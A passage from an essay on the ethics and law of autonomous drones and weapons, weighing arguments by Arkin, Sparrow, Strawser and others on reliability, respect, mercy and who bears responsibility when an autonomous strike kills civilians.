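These figures are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about drones. "Mistreatment" here meant hitting or kicking civilians or needlessly damaging their property, which happens in house searches and at checkpoints, where soldiers, unlike drone pilots, are close enough to hit or kick someone. The survey also found that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Since calm soldiers also mistreated civilians, removing anger would prevent at most half of the mistreatment, even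 if anger caused the whole difference.

The other causes Arkin lists include unclear orders, a poorly defined enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count. These come from commanders, and using a machine would not remove them. If a commander tells a drone without fear or anger to treat every adult man in an area as a fighter, it will do so more reliably than soldiers would. Language models in the cheating experiments were also more obedient than people.

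The third premise is a forecast. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives examples of the difficulty. A man may be carrying a rifle or a folded umbrella, and in some countries a man with a rifle may not be a fighter. A tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground. A badly wounded, unconscious soldier, whom the law protects, may look just like one lying in ambush. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2016, so software may now be able to tell a rifle from an umbrella. But recognizing that children climb on the tank takes local knowledge, which a sharper camera doesn't provide.

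Arkin proposes an "ethical governor" (software that blocks attacks that would break the rules) and a human operator who can step in. Sparrow replies that ethics can't be reduced to a list of rules, and that if we can't trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we can't trust it to detect when it needs help with one. The second objection seems too strong. A drone needs only a good sensor, not an understanding of ethics, to break off whenever it detects a person within 100 metres of its target, though this rule would make it abandon many lawful attacks.

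### Is "better than soldiers" good enough?

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports Arkin's standard, which requires a machine to perform better than the average soldier but not to be morally perfect. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, because each of those two civilians had a right not to be killed, whatever the average is.

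Sparrow's comparison is convincing when a soldier could have avoided killing any civilians. But an army may have to choose between two weapons that will each sometimes hit the wrong person. If the attack is justified and will go ahead either way, there is a strong case for using the weapon that kills fewer civilians.

However, some attacks might go ahead only because autonomous drones are available. Suppose piloted drones kill three civilians in every 100 strikes and autonomous drones kill two. If the army would make 100 strikes with piloted drones but makes 200 with autonomous ones because they are cheap and need no pilots, civilian deaths rise from three to four. According to Ethik und Militär (2014), Arkin acknowledges objections of this kind, including a lower threshold for going to war and "mission creep", the gradual expansion of a mission beyond its original purpose.

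A lower total can also hide a change in who dies. Suppose autonomous drones reduce civilian deaths in a district from 30 to 20 a year, but most of the 20 are farmers whose machinery the software misidentifies as rocket launchers. The farmers may be in more danger than before, even though the district as a whole is safer. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without simply adding up lives. They say the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, and they think some will. In this example, the army would have to give the farmers a justification beyond the lower total.

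Civilians might prefer the machine. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes, which were remotely piloted, to ground operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the civilians are choosing between two threats to their lives. He is right that their preference can't justify the attack. But once an army has decided to attack, the preference of the people in danger is still a reason to choose one weapon over another.

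### Can commanders give a machine their values?

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission on drones in 2014. It concluded that nobody could program an autonomous weapon to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground combat. Omand has since changed his mind because of progress in AI. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), he argues that an officer judging proportionality trades off values such as military effect, civilian harm, confidence and time. Commanders could give each value a weight, and software could apply the weights and keep a record.

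Omand doesn't provide a formula, but a simple invented one shows how this might work:

score = confidence in the target × military value − weight per civilian death × expected civilian deaths

Suppose the software is 90 percent sure that it has found a rocket launcher, which the commander has valued at 30 points, and it expects an attack to kill two civilians. If the commander counts each death as 10 points, the score is 0.9 × 30 − 10 × 2 = 7, and the drone attacks. At 15 points per death, the score is 27 − 30 = −3, and the drone holds fire.

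The record would be useful because an investigator could see that the commander had chosen 10, whereas a soldier who decides in three seconds leaves no comparable record. But it can't show that 10 was the right number, and the laws of war don't specify one. Under this scheme a person still makes the value judgement on the fourth rung of the ladder, but makes it in advance for a whole class of strikes, without seeing the village. The decision isn't completely delegated, but more of it is delegated than Omand's phrase "meaningful human authority" might suggest.

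The record would also be only as reliable as the numbers in it. The 90 percent and the two expected deaths would come from trained software, which can assign high confidence to wrong estimates. Omand thinks AI with such weights would probably make fewer errors than people do, but he doesn't cite a test of this.

He also appeals to speed and competition, citing warships that would have only seconds to respond to a drone swarm, and Russian and Chinese weapons that he says already kill without a human decision. The need for speed may justify automatic defence against uncrewed attackers, but it doesn't show that a drone should choose which people to kill on land. Russia and China's conduct doesn't make the killing right, though it affects how much another country loses by holding back.

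Militaries have also considered speeding up the human. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), Christian Enemark, who studies military ethics at the University of Southampton, examines connecting a fighter pilot's brain to a computer so that the pilot can keep up with several AI-enabled drones. He concludes that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The connection could weaken the pilot's moral agency, which it was supposed to preserve. It could also undermine a captured pilot's legal protection, presumably because captors couldn't be sure that someone with such an implant had stopped fighting.

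### The duty to protect one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies fighting a just war have a duty to use remotely piloted drones, based on his "principle of unnecessary risk". Under this principle, a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. The chosen means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Spears, guns and tanks all moved soldiers further from danger, and Strawser sees drones as the next step.

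*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends this duty to autonomous weapons. This adds little for a Reaper, whose pilot may already be on another continent. It matters more in Ukraine, where the enemy hunts FPV pilots working near the front. If a drone can find its own target, its crew might launch it from further back, or one crew might do the work of five.

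Strawser was reluctant to go this far. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones*. In a 2015 paper with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he found the extended argument compelling but also argued that there is a serious moral reason not to use autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible because the principle rules out needless risk only when the safer means is otherwise just. The duty to protect soldiers therefore can't settle whether it is just to let a machine choose whom to kill, which has to be decided first.

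Critics also worry that governments will start wars more readily if their soldiers are safe. Sparrow raises this objection to all robotic weapons, including piloted drones. Enemark (2023), in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, would allow armed drones only alongside troops, ships or crewed aircraft, so that a government can't use force without putting its own people at risk. That is almost the reverse of Strawser's principle, since it keeps people in danger to restrain their government. Enemark's condition makes more sense for a country considering strikes far from home than for one defending itself against an invasion, because the defender's soldiers are already in danger.

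### Must a killer have the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that wouldn't disappear as the technology improved. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains, they thought that existing objections depended too much on the shortcomings of current machines. Their own argument can be set out like this:

1. It is seriously wrong to kill someone in war unless the one who decides to kill does so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
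2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. The weapon can't act for reasons at all, because it has no understanding of why anything matters.
4. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins the army of a country fighting a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he obeys the rules of war and kills only lawful targets, most people would be disturbed by what he does and wouldn't want an army to recruit such men. Most people react similarly to a sociopath who follows the same rules but feels nothing about killing, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

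The example of the racist is less helpful than it looks, because he has a terrible reason for killing, while a machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue for autonomous weapons, which can't kill out of hatred as soldiers can. The example of the sociopath avoids this problem, but part of our unease about him may come from the fear that he will one day stop following the rules. It's hard to tell how uneasy we would be if we were certain that he wouldn't.

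Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that using autonomous weapons could be right overall, despite their objection, if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They say the same about an imaginary landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose its victims, and it would do so without the right reasons. It could still be a moral improvement, because ordinary mines kill soldiers and civilians alike. So even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support an absolute ban. It means that autonomous weapons would have to be clearly better than soldiers, not just as good.

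James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) rejects the argument as unsound. The second premise, that the weapon decides, may be the most open to attack. If the commander decides and the drone only carries out the decision, the commander's reasons are what count, and they may be good.

### Does killing by machine fail to respect the victim?

Other critics focus on the person who dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. In 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro had compared such decisions to those of a court. A fair trial requires a person to consider the case, so a machine wouldn't provide one even if it always reached the same verdicts as a judge.

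Sparrow develops the most detailed version, using Thomas Nagel's account of the morality of war. Nagel wrote that whatever we do to another person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject". A soldier may shoot an enemy because that man is fighting, but may not treat him as a mere obstacle. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument has these steps:

1. Even in war, people must respect the humanity of those they kill.
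2. Respect requires a relationship between persons, in which someone considers what makes the other a legitimate target.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses its target, nobody decides that this particular person should die.
4. Therefore the killing is disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow then raises the best objection himself. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there. A soldier who lays a mine can't know who will step on it, because that isn't yet settled. If these soldiers can respect their victims, so can a commander who launches an autonomous drone. Jenkins and Purves develop this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), their reply to Sparrow, and call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins also note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral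 Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally worse than being killed by a human.

If an autonomous drone replaces a mortar shell fired into a line of trees, the soldier hiding there loses little, since the mortar crew never considered him as an individual either. But an FPV pilot would have watched him through the camera, and a drone that replaces the pilot removes the only person who might have considered him. The third step is therefore true of many ordinary weapons, but it is a more serious complaint when a person could have made a decision about the individual and the army chose to do without it.

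Sparrow's second defence is that what counts as respect depends partly on shared conventions. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt and treats them "like vermin". As evidence, he cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to such weapons.

The comparison with cruise missiles doesn't refute this version, because people can find one means of killing degrading and not another. But Sparrow admits that it makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than many critics would like. People who told a pollster that they oppose killer robots may have been worried about malfunctions rather than respect. Opinions can also change, and a country under attack may come to admire the drones that defend it. Sparrow could reply that the duty to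 respect the enemy stays the same even if the ways of showing respect change. His case for a ban would still depend on people continuing to see these weapons as he does.

### Whose choice is it?

The argument from reasons and the argument from respect are both strongest if the drone itself chooses whom to kill. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a drone is just a tool, but they also praise its ability to make complex decisions without people. Sparrow points out that these two claims are hard to reconcile.

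Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that an autonomous weapon only seems to decide for itself. It can make complicated calculations, but only within limits set by its makers and users. Bellaby doesn't think this makes the weapons acceptable, because their users remain morally responsible for particular killings that they could neither control nor reasonably predict. A machine that could really reflect on its orders would have a choice of its own, but it might then reject them, which would make it useless as a weapon.

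The more a commander specifies, the more the choice seems to belong to the commander. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) sees little ethical difference between many autonomous munitions and a bullet, because a person decides to launch them with what should be enough information. A Harpy munition would destroy a radar on the roof of a school, which is a serious problem, but its crew know that it attacks radars and can plan accordingly. Horowitz is more worried about a drone that patrols an area looking for insurgents.

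In American "signature strikes", which Bellaby describes, people attack unidentified men whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. If a drone learned the pattern from data and carried out the strikes alone, its commander would have ordered it to kill insurgents, but the software would in effect determine who counts as one. Men loading a truck at night might match the pattern, and the commander might never have considered whether that is a reason to kill them. Calling the choice entirely the commander's would be misleading, even if the machine isn't a moral agent.

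### Mercy and refusal

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed the shot, but Orwell didn't fire, because the man seemed too much like himself. In a similar example from Horowitz, a soldier spares an enemy who looks about to surrender, where a robot would follow its orders.

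An engineer could program a drone to spare men who are holding up their trousers. Those men would live, which is what matters to them. But an army would have to write the rule in advance, and it has little reason to protect enemies it may lawfully attack. Orwell could make an exception because he was there and the decision was his.

Arkin's own sources suggest such reluctance can be common. He cites Army interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15 percent said they had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians have questioned these figures. Arkin treats them as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. They could also mean that many people hesitate to kill even when they are in danger, a restraint an autonomous weapon wouldn't have.

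Emotions can cause atrocities and stop them. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, many in anger after losing comrades. An American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, was so appalled that he landed between the soldiers and some surviving villagers and helped to evacuate them. A robot would have felt neither the anger nor the horror, and whether that would have saved lives depends on its orders.

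Mercy is also unreliable. Soldiers may spare people who resemble them and shoot those who don't, and a well-designed rule could be fairer. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is harder to replace. A government that wants to massacre civilians needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or tell others. With autonomous drones, it would need far fewer people. Arkin suggests that robots could watch soldiers and report their crimes. That might help against a rogue unit, but not against a government that controls the robots.

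Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make a related argument in a 2023 article, *Crimes of Dispassion*. They dispute the claim, often made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that killing without emotion is more humane. Some of the worst killing in history, they argue, was systematic rather than passionate, with people sorting victims into categories and processing them by routine. They think autonomous weapons encourage this because the software has to reduce people to data before it can attack them, and those in charge have less reason to see the targets as human. Even without full autonomy, staff who approve a long list of names at 20 seconds each may treat people the same way.

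Renic and Schwarz's argument weakens Arkin's second premise, because removing anger and fear doesn't remove the main causes of systematic killing. But the history doesn't show that every system leads to atrocity. Some systems can prevent harm, such as a checklist that stops a strike on a hospital.

### Would delegation spare operators guilt and trauma?

Armies might also delegate the decision to kill to protect their operators from psychological harm. Arkin describes the psychological damage of war, citing a study that found that 98 percent of soldiers who survived 60 days of continuous combat suffered some psychiatric trauma. Most of his evidence comes from people in physical danger, so we can infer little from it about pilots in a distant control room.

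Arkin fears that such pilots suffer too little, because distance allows a "numbed killing" without regret. Enemark points to the opposite problem, that a drone crew may watch someone closely through the camera before killing him, which can reveal the target's humanity in a way that few earlier weapons did. The evidence on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) suggests that distance doesn't protect crews completely. Horowitz cites research that found similar rates among drone pilots and pilots in the cockpit. In a 2014 study by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, about 4 percent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, a lower rate than among troops returning from deployment.

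PTSD rates can't measure how many operators feel guilty. Moral injury is the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes is wrong. A pilot can have it without ever having been afraid and without meeting the criteria for PTSD.

According to Enemark, the kind of strike matters. Operators often feel pride when they protect troops or civilians under attack. Killing someone who is far from any fighting and poses no immediate threat is harder to justify to oneself. Enemark would therefore limit armed drones to protecting people from immediate threats and give operators a formal right to refuse a strike they reasonably believe is wrong. Both measures would reduce moral injury by preventing some of the killings that cause it.

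An autonomous drone would probably spare some operators great distress by removing their view of the victim. Cadets in the Belgian experiments reported feeling less responsible when software helped them. But the victim would still die, and the person who launched the drone might later learn that it had killed a family and could feel guilty about deaths they had no chance to prevent. Autonomy would also increase the distance that Arkin says makes killing easier.

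Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's sociopathic soldier wouldn't suffer from hard moral choices either, but that is no reason to prefer him. Society owes its soldiers training, support and orders they can live with. If a strike would haunt any decent person who carried it out, an army should first ask whether the strike is right.

### Equipment and people

Sparrow agrees with Arkin that software could reliably recognise some military equipment, such as submarines, aircraft, tanks and artillery, within a limited area. He still wants a ban, because such equipment usually has people inside. The arguments apply differently depending on whether the target is a machine, a machine with a crew, or a person.

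| Target | Could better software answer concerns about mistakes? | Do the arguments from reasons and respect apply? | Could a human operator show mercy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone without a crew | Largely, if wreckage won't fall on civilians | No, since the target isn't a person | There is nobody to spare |
| Tank, warship or radar with a crew | Partly; its type is easy to recognise, but the crew may have surrendered or be unable to fight | Yes, for the crew | Sometimes, if the crew are visible or can signal |
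| Soldier on foot | Only if the software can also judge his behaviour and condition | Yes | Yes |

Few of the moral objections apply when one drone destroys another. When a drone attacks a crewed radar in an empty desert, it seems reasonable to say that the commander decides and the drone carries out the decision, much as a cruise missile would. Anyone who rejects this would also have to explain why the missile is acceptable.

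Letting a drone choose individual people as targets is much harder to justify. Supporters would have to show that the drone can tell who is fighting, who is surrendering and who is too badly wounded to do either, and that it makes clearly fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. They would also have to explain what would replace a soldier's ability to refuse. Arkin left recognising combatants to future research. Omand's plan to record a commander's weights would help investigators after a wrongful strike, but it wouldn't give anyone the chance to refuse the strike.

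## Who is responsible when a delegated decision kills the wrong people?

When an autonomous drone kills the wrong people, the commander who chose to use it is usually the best candidate for blame, if they could have foreseen the danger. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, which also happens when soldiers make honest mistakes. Criminal courts can convict fewer people than are to blame, because the main war crimes against civilians require intent. The victims' best legal claim is often against the state that used the drone.

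### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if the person had enough control to prevent it and either knew the relevant facts or was at fault for not knowing them. A pilot who fires at a bus in plain view meets both conditions. He would lack control if a hidden fault sent the missile off course, and he would lack knowledge if headquarters had wrongly told him that the bus was full of troops.

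With ordinary machines, these conditions divide responsibility between users and manufacturers. Matthias gives the example of a candle in *The responsibility gap*. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that a lit candle can start a fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that.

Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn upset this division. In his example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it went into use. Such machines learn by trial and error, so their designers have to let them make mistakes. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, because nobody has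 enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it.

Today's drones fit this argument less well than the elevator does. None of the drones in the earlier sections is known to keep learning in flight. Their makers train the software beforehand, so engineers can test the version that will fly. They can't predict what it will do with every muddy truck, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a particular machine will work. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. For example, a driver who races through a village is to blame if he hits someone, even though he didn't know he would.

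### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were.
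2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices they couldn't predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the orders influenced its choice without determining it.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because that would require us to be able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
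5. Therefore nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Few people dispute that the machine itself can't be responsible. Erskine (2024) gives another reason for this in *AI and the future of IR*, arguing that a moral agent must be able to reflect on its reasons for acting and understand what morality requires, which current machines can't do.

The step about the commander is much weaker. Sparrow agrees that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. He thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, and he compares such a weapon to a child soldier instead. Children make real decisions, so their commander doesn't fully control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility for killing.

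The comparison with child soldiers seems to count against Sparrow's conclusion, since most people would blame the commander for sending children to fight at all. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting child soldiers and using them in combat, but it did not convict him for what the children did in battle. A commander who launches an autonomous drone may likewise be responsible for using it without being fully responsible for each death it causes.

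### The commander chose to send it

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. If the commander had kept the drone on the ground, the people it killed would have survived. That is a form of control even if the commander couldn't determine which vehicle the drone would hit. Commanders rarely have more control than this over human troops. *Command Responsibility* (2021) points out that commanders don't directly control each engagement but are still responsible for whether their forces obey the laws of war. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command to determine who is responsible.

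Himmelreich's reply works only if the commander had a real choice about using the drone. It also deals only with control, not knowledge. A commander who controlled the launch but had no way of knowing that the software confuses buses with trucks could still fail the knowledge condition.

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) separate responsibility for using a machine that might cause harm from responsibility for the harm itself. They think a commander can bear responsibility for the use, but some responsibility for the outcome always remains unassigned. They compare this with an experiment by Kneer and Christen, who asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about a case based on Sparrow's. German and American participants held a commander more responsible for sending an autonomous aircraft than for sending a human pilot, while Japanese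 participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. But participants in all three countries blamed the commander of the autonomous aircraft less than they blamed a human pilot who did the same thing as the aircraft.

The experiment shows how people assign blame, but not who deserves it. There may also be no blame missing. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, whom Oimann and Salatino cite, see no reason to expect the same amount of blame in both cases. A pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers has done something monstrous. If a drone kills them because of a rare software error, there may be less wrongdoing for anyone to answer for.

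That is reasonable for a single accident, but armies also choose which weapons to use. Oimann and Salatino warn that commanders might overuse machines because the machines make convenient scapegoats.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal, made by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard in 2022, is to allow an autonomous weapon only if someone volunteers beforehand to take responsibility for actions that nobody could foresee (recounted in Chomanski's *A Moral Bind*, 2023). Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit because the person hopes nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does. They consider it permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so it wouldn't justify most combat drones. Champagne and Tonkens go further with a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does as a condition of holding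 office.

A general who has to sign for 5,000 drones has a strong reason to ask how the manufacturer tested them, and the victims' families know whom to question. But signing doesn't give her any more knowledge or control. Imprisoning her for an error that no test could have revealed would be the injustice to officers that Sparrow wants to avoid. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore a better basis for duties such as explaining what happened, resigning or arranging compensation than for punishment.

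### Ordinary war has gaps too

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, replies that soldiers already kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible. A reliable missile may malfunction, or a soldier may honestly mistake a car for a tank. Heller thinks a responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers.

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people who had watched a car for hours mistook its driver for an Islamic State operative. People made the decision to strike, yet a US Air Force review found no violation of law and the Pentagon punished nobody.

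Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst feels the commander pushed for a low estimate of civilian deaths, while the commander believes the analyst's information was good. AI adds more people who could be blamed, including those who label training images. Bo also doubts anyone can make Heller's comparison, because armies publish few statistics on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors often cause each other.

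It is also unclear whether a "larger" gap means more wrongful strikes with nobody at fault or a higher share of them. Suppose soldiers make 100 wrongful strikes and investigators find someone at fault in 30, leaving 70 with nobody at fault. Drones make only 50, but investigators find someone at fault in five, leaving 45. The number falls, but the share rises from 70 to 90 percent, so a victim's family is less likely to have someone to hold responsible. Heller could point to the lower number. Sparrow's objection is closer to the higher share, because he accepts occasional accidents but rejects weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

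### The moral crumple zone

People can be blamed for an automated system's failure even when nobody is responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure and so protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. According to Bo, Elish found that automated systems gradually took over more control of aircraft, but responsibility stayed with the pilots. People blamed the nearest operators for accidents in which supposedly foolproof technology had failed.

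In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. They blamed the safety driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But she was the only person prosecuted, although others had designed the system and decided how to supervise it.

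Commanders can use the same technology to feel less responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, compares AI to a "moral car wash", because confidence scores and approval procedures can make a killing feel technically authorised rather than like something they are personally responsible for. Investigators might therefore blame an operator who had little control over a strike, while a commander who had more control feels blameless.

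Sparrow noticed a related problem with human approval. If a fighter pilot's display wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile and the pilot has no time to check, it is doubtful that the pilot is responsible for attacking it. A person who approves an attack therefore doesn't necessarily deserve the blame for it.

### Intent and recklessness in war crimes

The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. If someone sends a drone to look for military trucks and it attacks a bus by mistake, this charge fails because the person didn't intend to attack the bus. A separate crime covers launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. That charge also fails if an unexpected software error caused the harm, because the person didn't know it would happen.

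Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court has generally required more than recklessness. A commander who used a drone knowing that it often confused buses with trucks might therefore be guilty before one court but not the other. Negligence alone usually isn't a war crime, though armies can discipline people for it.

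Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on risks that people knew about and on failures to supervise, because people will increasingly watch machines instead of attacking directly. A prosecutor would still have to show that the user or developer could have foreseen the harm, which may be impossible if nobody can explain what the software did. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system.

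### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they neither ordered nor wanted. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court must establish that the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

The doctrine of command responsibility works when a human subordinate commits a crime with a drone. If an operator deliberately sends drones at buses and the commander ignores the reports, both may be guilty. The doctrine works badly when the drone itself makes the mistake, because a drone can't commit a crime or be punished. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think the doctrine will have to change. According to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, one difficulty is that nobody has settled what a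 commander can reasonably foresee when using such weapons.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and apply command responsibility to developers and procurement officers as well as military commanders. They would also hold people liable as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

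There is good reason to blame someone who knowingly relies on dangerous software, but the rest of the proposal stretches both doctrines. A developer usually can't recall a drone that an army has launched, so it is odd to call the developer the drone's commander. Accessories normally assist someone else's crime, so Scharf and Bazzy also need the idea of a "digital co-perpetrator". Courts could avoid both ideas by asking whether a person used the weapon recklessly, if their law allows that charge.

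The case of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita shows what can happen if courts relax the knowledge requirement. An American military commission sentenced him to death after the Second World War for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. As Oimann and Salatino recount, prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered or known about the atrocities, and he said he had lost contact with his forces. Many commanders of autonomous drones will also have no contact with their drones.

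### State responsibility

A claim against a state doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. Soldiers launch the drone, so the state can't escape responsibility by saying the software chose the target. Erskine's account of moral agency also supports blaming the state itself, because organisations can deliberate and act on reasons in ways that current machines can't.

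The victims still need to show that the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as a breach. Foreign states are also usually immune in national courts, so victims often need their own government to take up the claim. Iran did so after the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting legal responsibility.

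### A bus on the supply road

In an invented case, a commander wants to stop military trucks on a road behind enemy lines. Staff officers draw a search area around 10 kilometres of the road. An operator checks the area on a screen, approves it and launches a drone that is allowed to attack any military truck it finds within 40 minutes. The software mistakes a civilian bus for a truck, and the drone destroys it, killing 14 people, although nobody wanted to attack a bus.

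| Candidate | What they controlled | What would make them blameworthy | Possible legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers and manufacturer | Training, testing and warnings | Hiding tests in which the software confused buses with trucks | A civil or criminal case in their own country |
| Officials who approved the drone | Acceptance tests and limits on use | Never testing it on civilian vehicles | Discipline, or prosecution for serious neglect |
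| Commander | Whether, where and when to use it | Knowing that buses used the road | Discipline; a war-crimes charge where recklessness is enough |
| Operator | Approving the area and launching | Ignoring a report of civilian traffic | The same, depending on what the operator knew |
| Drone | Nothing for which it could answer | Nothing | None |
| State | The forces, their weapons and their procedures | Failing to take feasible precautions | Compensation |

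Suppose that, according to the manual, the software mistakes one bus in 50 for a military truck, and the commander has a report that ten buses will use the road during the search. If the drone sees all ten before it finds a real truck, the chance that it will attack one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A commander who knows both facts and launches without an urgent reason looks reckless, because he or she has taken a serious risk with other people's lives, but is still far from knowing that the drone will attack a bus.

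If the commander orders 20 such flights, the chance that at least one drone will attack a bus rises to about 98 percent. The commander can then be almost sure that civilians will die, but cannot know on which flight. A court might not count this as knowledge, because war-crimes charges usually concern particular attacks. Morally, spreading a near-certain harm over 20 flights does not seem to excuse it.

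The operator's share of the responsibility depends on what approving the area involved. If the task was only to check that the map matched the order, the operator is responsible for that check and not for whether the software can recognise a bus. If the operator had the report about the buses and didn't pass it on, they share the blame with anyone else who ignored it.

Now suppose that the army had tested how the drone handled buses, a reconnaissance flight that morning had found no civilian traffic, and the driver had taken the closed road to escape shelling. Everyone may have acted reasonably. If so, no one is morally to blame, much as no one would be if a mortar crew had hit the bus. The state still owes the families an explanation, and it could choose to compensate them even if it broke no rule.

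### Five seconds to veto

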